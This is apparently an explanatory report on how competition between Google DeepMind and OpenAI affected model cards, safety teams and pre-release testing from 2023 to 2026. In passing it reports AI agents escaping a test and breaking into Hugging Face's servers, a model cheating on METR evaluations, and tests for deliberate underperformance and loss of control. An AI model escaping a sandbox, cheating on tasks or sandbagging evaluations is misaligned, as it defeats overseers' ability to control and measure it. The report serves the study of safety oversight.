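In April 2023 Google merged its research group Google Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, and put DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in charge. Pichai said the aim was faster progress and that the new unit would build systems "more safely and responsibly". The merger makes it harder to compare Google's earlier and later safety reviews, because different managers with a different research culture took over its most advanced AI work.

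Google had also become more secretive about its research. Two people told the Washington Post that in February 2023 Dean instructed researchers to hold back papers until Google had turned the findings into products. His staff had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, and he said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading them. Some researchers feared that requiring extra approvals would make it easier to suppress critical work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was imposing a six-month delay on generative AI papers it considered strategic.

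These limits are good evidence that competition changed Google's behavior but poor evidence that the company did less safety work. Withholding a safety finding leaves other developers' users less protected, but withholding a method for building better models keeps it from rivals and may even slow a race. In the same month as the Financial Times report, 30 current and former Google DeepMind employees published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a long study of how to prevent severe harm from future systems. Google was already blocking critical papers before it had a competitive reason to be secretive, as its disputes with Gebru and El Mhamdi show.

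Google DeepMind's written commitments grew over the same period. It published the first version of its safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, on May 17, 2024, and dates later versions to February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI or Anthropic led Epoch AI's capability index at each of these dates, so Google made and revised its promises while it was behind. This is only weak evidence against the laggard claim, because such promises require little at first and the first version came out days before an AI summit in Seoul at which governments asked companies for such commitments.

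### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. Less than a year earlier, in one of its Seoul commitments, it had agreed to publish its models' abilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. The missing card made that commitment harder to believe. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". The card is dated April 16, about three weeks after the public first got access.

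Google explained in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the models became generally available. Reports on dangerous abilities would follow separately. This policy allows a developer to release a model to the public as a preview before outsiders see the full safety results. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the card "meager". He warned on X that Google might no longer publish separate results for versions of a model that it had trained further for coding or cybersecurity, although these might behave quite differently from the original.

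In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had published more results by then. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google's reporting on chemical and biological risks as moderately detailed, Anthropic's as highly detailed, and DeepSeek's as nonexistent. Much of the damage therefore came from the delay, which left users and outside researchers without the results when the model was new.

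Gemini 2.5 Pro put Google in first place on Epoch AI's index, but Google's reporting on the model was worse than usual. This is weaker evidence against the idea that leaders are more careful than it first appears, because companies test models and prepare their documents before release, and OpenAI was ahead in those months. Google may have hurried because it was trying to take the lead. Its position during those months is a better guide to the pressure it was under than its position on launch day.

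### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Reporting improved when Google regained first place with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is dated November 18, the day of the release. Google says the card contains more essential information than earlier ones, but the additions it mentions concern training data, distribution and intended uses rather than dangerous abilities. A separate report under the Frontier Safety Framework was more important for safety. In it, Google explains how it looked for situations in which the model could help someone cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and concedes that its estimates of that harm are highly uncertain.

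| Model | First release | Position on Epoch AI's index | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | First, by under 2 months | Card about three weeks late |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Behind OpenAI | Card dated August 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | First, by over 2 months | Card on release day and a separate safety report |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Behind OpenAI | Card dated February 19 |
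| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026, to selected partners | No score | Card dated October 13 and a separate safety report |

The lead probably did not cause this improvement. Google had prepared the documents while OpenAI was ahead, and it had already published a model card promptly for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that August. It is at least as plausible that Google was responding to the criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro, or to the European rules for general-purpose AI models that began to apply in August 2025. Google's lead was also too short for it to feel secure, because OpenAI declared its own "code red" and was back in first place in December. The fuller report also does not prove that Google tested the model for longer.

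During 2026 Google fell behind again. Pichai said in May that the next major model would arrive in June, but the expected model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, never came out. According to Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, Axios reported in July that the delay was partly due to poor morale at Google DeepMind. The delay should therefore not count as a sacrifice for safety. On September 30 Google released the next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders. The company took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process and said it would widen access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers.

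Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It covers independent testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation risks, and whether the model might notice a test and deliberately underperform. It also assesses whether people could lose control of the model and whether it cheats or oversteps its instructions. Google published far less than this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the new report came after a year in which Google had mostly trailed its competitors.

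Google started with defenders instead of selling Argon to everyone at once, as a company that hurries whenever it is behind would have done. But Argon's hacking ability gave Google a reason to do this whether or not it was behind, and the government process gave it another. Bloomberg also reported that some employees found the model disappointing, which Google denied. If those employees were right, Google lost less by waiting than it seems.

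Google's next release was quicker. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) introduced a stronger model with advanced cybersecurity abilities on October 28, and Google made it available to developers, businesses and consumers 13 days later. On November 23, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed Argon but not Carbon. Google may have published Carbon's results elsewhere, so the missing entry does not yet show a repeat of what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

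## OpenAI's safety teams, 2020–2026

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI dissolved three teams it had created to prepare for advanced AI, and in the summer of 2026 it reorganized most of its remaining safety staff. Several people who left accused the company of neglecting safety for its products. Over the same years, OpenAI went from a lead of about ten months to second place behind Anthropic. If a shrinking lead makes a company spend less on safety, the dissolutions and departures should cluster when rivals were catching up.

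### The first departures

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 and founded Anthropic. OpenAI had few close rivals at the time, so competition is unlikely to have caused the departures. They did create a new competitor, and by November 2022 OpenAI was reportedly hurrying to launch ChatGPT because executives feared a chatbot from Anthropic.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2024. John Schulman, a co-founder who worked on alignment, moved to Anthropic in August. Lilian Weng, who led the safety systems team, left in November and joined a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Safety staff who leave OpenAI often strengthen its rivals, so departures and competition would rise together even if competition caused none of the departures.

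### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. It gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI had used on GPT-4, fails once people can no longer tell which answers are good. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as capable as a human alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

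In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. The words "to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, and the company went on to use 1,000 units over the four years, the pledge would come to 20 units, or 2% of the total. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it described the promise, so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI would devote a fifth of its future computing power to the problem.

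OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem of superintelligence, without setting a schedule, and expected many teams besides Superalignment to contribute. Not all of Superalignment's members were new to the company's safety staff, since Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

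### What the team received

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after just over ten months. Sutskever and Leike had resigned that week, and the company moved the team's roughly 25 members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six anonymous people familiar with the team, who agreed that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Executives gave it far less in the regular quarterly budget and routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had prevented it from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

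These accounts do not quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. If OpenAI had spread the computing power evenly, it would have had to provide only about 4% of the July 2023 amount by the time it dissolved the team. However, executives kept refusing the team's requests when it had received far less than the full 20%, and then closed it with more than three years of the pledge left. OpenAI probably would not have done either if it had planned to provide most of the computing power later.

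OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. On August 1, 2024, after US senators had sent the company a critical letter, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduced the post.

If this new promise covered all the computing power in the example above, OpenAI would have to commit at least 200 units instead of 20. But it could now also count its work on the safety of existing products, which it had described in 2023 as separate from Superalignment. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* reported an objection, in a note attached to Altman's post, that the 20% had been meant for the group whose leaders had left. That is slightly overstated,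 because OpenAI had always expected other teams to contribute, but the original pledge was for controlling superintelligence, not for safety in general.

### Counting the people who left

The best-known estimate of how many safety staff OpenAI lost comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there from 2022 until April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 employees had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work. By August 2024, he said, nearly half had left and only about 16 remained. The article names ten who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman.

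Kokotajlo did not explain how he counted. He had left four months earlier, so he probably relied partly on former colleagues, and his count depends on whose work he considered AGI safety. His starting figure is plausible because Superalignment alone had about 25 members. But he seems to have counted only those who remained from the original group, not new hires, and he left out people working on the safety of current products. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

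The estimate is now more than two years old, and a newer one would be harder to interpret. According to company figures quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday in August 2026. With enough computing power, a safety team could lose half its members and still do more work. Knowing how much computing power goes to safety has therefore become more important relative to knowing the number of staff.

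### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's work to other departments. Brundage had co-written the 2019 paper on how racing can erode safety. In his farewell statement, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and he gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

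Mission Alignment was a smaller loss. Altman had announced the team in September 2024, and by February 2026 OpenAI had reassigned its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company told reporters that they would do similar work in their new roles and that such changes were routine, Data Phoenix reported. The team's end is poor evidence that OpenAI was doing less technical safety research, because OpenAI had designed it to explain the company's mission to the public and to its own employees, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Ftrain. Gizmodo, however, took the team for a successor to Superalignment. Joshua Achiam, its leader, became "chief futurist" and left OpenAI five months later without giving one specific reason.

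### Preparedness and the changes of 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness team, founded in late 2023, mattered more for the company's releases because it assessed whether new models could help cause a catastrophe, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its leadership changed often. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by April 2025 to work on healthcare. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work under a committee of employees. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead preparedness.

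In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, points out that OpenAI had already put its safety organization under a research leader once in the previous two years. The same month, the company disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

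The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts differ mainly over whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the change is weak evidence that the safety staff shrank. Constantin's more serious worry is that no single team now considers all the risks together. Scandinaro has moved to studying AI that improves itself.

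Around October 1 OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in. He said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email, although it had given her access for recruiting and she had later asked it to remove that access. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three feared their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to speak and might end METR's work at the company. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI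 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no details, so outsiders can't yet judge who is right.

### Did the losses follow OpenAI's rank?

| Date | Change | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Anthropic's founders leave | Few close rivals |
| July 2023 | Superalignment begins, with the 20% pledge | First, by about 10 months or more |
| May 2024 | Superalignment ends | Exchanging first place with Anthropic, far ahead in revenue |
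| October 2024 | AGI Readiness ends | First, and 6 months ahead by December |
| By April 2025 | Several teams share Preparedness work | First until late March, then briefly behind Google |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment ends | First, by 1 to 5 months |
| July 2026 | Safety teams move under research, and Preparedness reportedly ends | Behind Anthropic in capability and revenue |
| October 2026 | Three safety employees lose their jobs | Behind Anthropic in revenue |

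OpenAI made its generous pledge to Superalignment while it had a long lead, as the shrinking-lead claim predicts, but it also refused the team's requests for computing power during that lead. GPT-4 was the best model until the end of February 2024, so Superalignment spent most of its existence inside the only comfortable lead that any developer has clearly had since 2023. The team ended about three months after OpenAI lost that lead, which seems to fit the claim, although the trouble over computing power had already begun.

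OpenAI's commercial success may explain the refusals better. Computing power used for long-term research could not serve ChatGPT's customers or train the next model, and OpenAI was already short of it when GPT-4 came out. The company with the most customers gives up the most revenue when it sets chips aside for safety. Competition may also have contributed. The gap between OpenAI's best model and the next company's had more than halved by August 2023, and executives could expect stronger competitors.

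If competition had forced OpenAI's safety cuts, one might expect the company to reverse some of them after it retook first place in September 2024. Instead, it ended AGI Readiness within weeks and did not bring back Superalignment, even when its lead reached about six months that December. The lead had shrunk to less than a month by late February, so perhaps executives never felt safe enough to rebuild anything. If so, only very long leads would make a company more careful, and such leads have almost disappeared.

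The summer of 2026 fits the competitive explanation best. OpenAI was behind Anthropic on both measures, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a source who said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was building a leadership team that he hoped would overtake Anthropic among business customers. The head of ethics and a former leader of the safety teams left that summer. However, the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer left too, as OpenAI prepared to go public, and another source called the departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Because the shake-up also reached the sales department, it is weak evidence about safety in particular.

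### What the leavers said about competition

Leike gave the best-known explanation for leaving. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Leike did not mention rivals, and his statement is consistent with OpenAI favoring products either because competitors were catching up or because products make money.

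Kokotajlo did bring up competition. He had called the race to develop AGI reckless, and he told Goldman that employees had incentives to conclude that humanity would benefit if their own company won. That describes a lasting attitude more than a reaction to a lost lead. He also complained that the communications and lobbying staff had too much influence over what researchers could publish. Brundage came closest to the standard argument when he warned that a "zero-sum mentality" makes people more likely to cut corners on safety, but he was arguing for cooperation with China, not describing a particular decision at OpenAI. Balesni, one of the three employees fired in 2026, blamed the company's near-term corporate interests, which again could mean competition or simply profit.

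None of these people described a time when a rival's progress led OpenAI to cut a safety team. Their silence is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because employees who left before May 2024 had a strong financial reason to say little. Until then, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back departing employees' equity if they criticized the company. Altman said that he had not known of the provision and that OpenAI had never used it, and the company later dropped it.

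### The board crisis

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it, then publicly regretted his part when the staff rebelled. The company rehired Altman within days, and Sutskever and several other directors left the board. Sutskever never returned to work, although he did not formally resign until May 2024.

The board crisis explains Superalignment's collapse better than OpenAI's rank does. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting computing power grew worse after the crisis. GPT-4 was still in first place at the time. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over the budget, and he had just tried to remove the chief executive who now controlled it. The crisis also led some employees to leave. Kokotajlo said that the removal of three directors concerned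 with AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal" for him.

The crisis may have worsened an existing problem rather than created one. One source told Kahn that the team had been short of computing power from the beginning, and Kokotajlo's doubts predated the crisis. The crisis is also a much less plausible cause of what happened in 2026, when most of the people involved had been gone for two years.

### Research direction and the spreading of staff

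Altman and Brockman answered Leike by describing a different approach to safety, in which practical experience with models would guide the work. They wanted rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn understood this as a move away from theories about future systems and toward testing the models OpenAI was building. Executives who believed in that approach could have cut Superalignment's budget without wanting to spend less on safety overall. Many prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Meta's Yann LeCun, thought worries about superintelligence were exaggerated.

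But Superalignment's plan went beyond theory. It called for experiments on existing models, including deliberately training some to misbehave to test whether the team's methods would catch them. And if OpenAI had only moved investment between kinds of safety work, it could have answered Leike by showing how much computing power the other kind received. Altman came closest when he restated the 20% pledge, but he did not say how much computing power the company was actually using for safety.

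OpenAI has most often explained the changes by saying that safety work continues in other teams. Kokotajlo, a critic, gave this some support when he told Goldman that some former Superalignment members were still doing similar work in their new teams. Spreading safety staff through a company can also make sense if it puts them closer to the products they test. OpenAI's explanation works well for Mission Alignment and possibly for Preparedness, but it can't account for the refused computing power or the roughly 14 people who left the company.

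Spreading out safety staff and competing harder may also be parts of the same change. According to WIRED, Chen wrote in the July 2026 memo that placed the safety teams under Glaese that demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was training new models more often, which left much less time between releases. He did not blame Anthropic or any other rival for the faster schedule, but he presented the reorganization as a response to it. The time OpenAI gave its testers before each release is therefore a more direct measure of the pressure than the names of its teams.

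## OpenAI's pre-release safety testing, 2024–2026

OpenAI did at least six months of safety work on GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. Two years later, some of the people testing its o3 model said they had less than a week. People who argue that competition erodes safety cite this contrast more than any other, and much of it is accurate. But OpenAI was already rushing tests in May 2024, well before most of the competitors now blamed for the rushing had caught up. It later gave outside testers more time for GPT-5, and in August 2026 it paused some of its training while it was behind Anthropic.

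### A week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, adopted in December 2023, requires tests for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first major launch under the framework. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into about a week to meet the launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

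In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported a similar figure, nine days. Its sources said executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after GPT-4o came out. Safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to check their results. This is the clearest reported case of OpenAI shortening a safety test because of a particular event at a rival. The test took place about ten weeks after GPT-4 lost first place, which fits the shrinking-lead claim.

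But the week covers only part of the testing. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects what companies and evaluators have disclosed about outside testers' access. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. According to the GPT-4o system card, outside experts tried to make various versions of the model misbehave from early March until late June, and about ten weeks of that fell before the launch. GPT-4's six months included this broader kind of work, and the Preparedness Framework did not exist then, so a drop "from six months to a week" compares two different activities. It is fairer to compare six months with ten weeks, which is still a large drop.

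OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, 12 weeks after the model's launch. It had published GPT-4's system card on the day of that model's release.

### What evaluators said about their time

After GPT-4o, most of the evidence that includes dates comes from METR, the nonprofit that grew out of outside tests of GPT-4's autonomy. The table combines statements from METR, OpenAI and the press. A dash means the length is unknown.

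| Release | Model | Reported length of testing | Who reported it | Final version tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | About a week for catastrophic risks, about 10 weeks for outside experts | Washington Post, OpenAI | Outside experts had various earlier versions |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 6 days (12 for the smaller o1-mini) | METR | Unclear |
| February 2025 | Deep Research | – | – | Unclear; system card 23 days after release |
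| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 7 days | OpenAI, about METR | No, an earlier version |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | – | – | No system card |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Under a week for some testers of o3, 15 days or 3 weeks for METR | Financial Times, OpenAI, METR | "Near final", according to OpenAI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 weeks of work, with access 4 weeks before release | METR | Work began on a pre-release version |
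| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 weeks | METR | Partly, after work on an earlier version |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 8 days | OpenAI, about the biosecurity group SecureBio | Two pre-release versions |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | METR | Yes |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | Unclear |

METR had six days with o1-preview, 15 to 21 with o3 and about 21 with GPT-5, so its time did not shrink steadily, even though OpenAI's rivals were closer in 2025 than in late 2024. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of the largest risks. METR's access to GPT-5 began 20 business days before the release. Among the other OpenAI models in the table, only GPT-4o came as close to that standard, counting the time its outside experts had.

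The six days METR had to test o1-preview are hard to reconcile with either explanation of GPT-4's long testing, OpenAI's lead or the model's novelty. The o1 models were the first reasoning models released by any company. OpenAI was regaining the lead and would be six months ahead by December. If novelty or a lead of that size were enough to make a company willing to wait, METR should have had more time. Before OpenAI released the full version of o1 that December, METR again tested an earlier version.

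Evaluators also depend on the company they are evaluating. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust oversight. Testers who want access to the next model have some reason to soften their criticism, so their published statements may understate the problem.

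### The Financial Times investigation

On April 11, 2025, five days before o3's release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate recent models. It cited eight people familiar with the tests, who also called them less thorough and short of resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some o3 testers had less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

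The newspaper also found that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. Companies keep training a model during testing, so the released version can have abilities that nobody has checked. METR tested earlier versions of GPT-4.5 and o1. The autonomy tests of GPT-4 also used an earlier version, so the practice predates the faster schedule.

The third finding concerned misuse. OpenAI had promised to find out how dangerous its models could become if an attacker customized them, for example by training them further on virology papers. The Financial Times reported that the company had done so only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model. OpenAI's report on o3-mini, for example, included biology results for a customized GPT-4o but none for a customized o1 or o3-mini. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the public deserved to know if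 the company was not keeping its promise. This may be the most serious of the three findings, because testing the ordinary model for longer would not show how dangerous a customized version could be.

The sources blamed competition. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* name Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to outpace. Only TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) adds DeepSeek, and it is a brief retelling with no original reporting. The testers were in a better position to know how much time they had than why they had it, since executives set the release dates.

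OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. It said the versions it tested were essentially identical to those it released, and that there was no agreed way to test customized models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Some of the evidence published with o3 supports OpenAI. METR had 15 days or three weeks for testing, longer than the Financial Times article might suggest, although the article said only that some testers had less than a week. But METR itself found the time short. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's statement that it had tested o3 only with simple supporting software and expected more effort to bring out better performance. A hurried test can therefore make a model look less capable than it is.

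OpenAI released o3 under a new version of its Preparedness Framework, published the day before. The new version relied more on automated tests and allowed the company to relax some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them.

### How much a day of testing is worth

OpenAI's reply raises a real problem with counting days, since automation can shorten a test without weakening it.

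*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how tests can show that an AI system is at least as dangerous as some level but miss worse abilities. The tests' sensitivity, *r*, is how readily they detect a danger that is there. If *r* is the same at every level, the probability that the tests underestimate the system by at least *d* units of danger is e<sup>−*rd*</sup>. The chance of underestimating it by one unit or more is 14% with a sensitivity of 2, and 37% with a sensitivity of 1. The formula does not include calendar time, so in this model a shorter test is worse only if it lowers *r*. Automation could raise *r* even as the number of days falls.

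The paper also names competition between developers as one cause of poor testing, because competition can prevent the build-up of testing resources or stop companies from acting on test results. The argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't estimate *r* for any company.

METR's work on GPT-5 shows that a safety test can improve in ways other than length. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), AI software read through the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. It also helped METR judge whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model, which gave METR more confidence in its results. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 were therefore probably considerably more informative than three weeks with o3.

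Shorter tests are also to be expected when a new model is only slightly more capable than the last. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 40 minutes, up from 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be catastrophic, so it mainly had to check that the new model was a modest improvement, and two weeks may have been enough for that. However, METR's conclusion relied partly on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not independently verify.

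Neither argument justifies every short test. o1-preview was a substantial advance, and automated tests can detect only the dangers that somebody has thought of. If GPT-4's testers took two months to find some of its abilities, the hard part was presumably working out what to try.

By 2026, the number of days of testing had become even less informative. METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, another version without some of its restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning, which was better access than it had to most earlier models. But it couldn't measure the model's abilities reliably because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A few more days with the same tasks would probably not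 have narrowed this range much. METR still concluded, partly from other test results that OpenAI shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

### DeepSeek R1 and the spring of 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, and let anyone download it. R1 was slightly weaker than o1 but much cheaper to use. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Few people outside the industry had thought of DeepSeek as a rival to OpenAI, so R1's release is a good test of the new-entrant claim.

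Sam Altman's public reaction seems to confirm the claim. He called R1 impressive, welcomed the competition and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", a rare public acknowledgement by a chief executive that a rival's launch had changed his company's schedule. A few days later he told Reddit users that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in earlier years.

Altman did not say which releases he meant. The next one, o3-mini, came out on January 31, but OpenAI had set that schedule before R1 appeared. Altman had announced on January 17 that the company had settled on a final version and would release it in about two weeks. A better candidate is Deep Research, a tool that uses a version of o3 to search the web and write reports. It reached OpenAI's highest-paying subscribers on February 2. OpenAI published the system card on February 25, when it was offering the tool to more customers,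 and wrote there that it had tested Deep Research for catastrophic risks before the first launch. If so, OpenAI did not skip the testing, although it published the evidence late.

In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, without a system card. A spokesperson said it was not a frontier model. Heidecke later added that it was less capable than o3 and introduced no new ways of interacting with a model. That standard is defensible, and OpenAI included GPT-4.1 in a website of safety results that it opened in May. But the company had decided on its own which models needed a report, and only after the fact. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card less than three weeks before GPT-4.1.

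Two established companies published less within a few weeks of each other, soon after an entrant's success, which roughly fits the new-entrant claim, but the longer record makes DeepSeek a less convincing cause. OpenAI had published GPT-4o's system card 12 weeks late in 2024, while Deep Research's was about three weeks late. METR had six days with o1-preview, before R1 existed, then seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and at least twice as long with o3. DeepSeek may have made OpenAI release some products sooner, but the hurried testing had begun at least eight months earlier.

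DeepSeek's arrival probably also lowered the industry's average amount of outside testing before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes OpenAI's participation as a partnership in its list of evaluations. METR had to test R1 without DeepSeek's involvement, and published its report more than six weeks after the model's release.

### The alarm after Gemini 3

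Google took first place with Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. According to press reports, he postponed projects including advertising, shopping and health assistants. None of these was a safety project, so the most direct effect of the code red was to shift effort from other products to ChatGPT.

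OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. The report does not mention safety tests, but one might infer that a release that left no time to improve the model also left little time to examine it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that the model had been in development for months and that the code red was not the reason for its release that week.

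METR lists no reports on OpenAI models for the seven months between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out the day after Gemini 3, and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The gap began just as Google overtook OpenAI, which looks suspicious, but it continued after OpenAI regained first place in December and built a lead of up to five months. Other groups also tested OpenAI's models during the gap, including SecureBio, which had eight days with GPT-5.5. METR chooses what to work on, so the gap may reflect its own priorities as much as OpenAI's haste.

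### Releases that OpenAI delayed

OpenAI has also delayed models for safety reasons when competition gave it good reason to hurry. In July 2025, it was about to release its first open-weight language model (one that anyone can download and modify) since GPT-2. On July 11, Altman postponed the release for further safety tests, saying that OpenAI could not take the model back once people had downloaded it.

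OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5, about three weeks later than planned. It also published an experiment in which its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" risk level in OpenAI's framework. Almost four months earlier, the Financial Times had accused OpenAI of neglecting this kind of test.

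Chinese companies dominated open-weight models at the time, and one of them, Moonshot AI, released its powerful Kimi K2 the same day Altman announced the delay. OpenAI therefore delayed its release even though it was behind in this market, which counts against the laggard claim. But Kimi K2 may also have given OpenAI a commercial reason to improve its own model first. The delay also cost OpenAI little, because it earned nothing directly from a free download and kept selling its better models.

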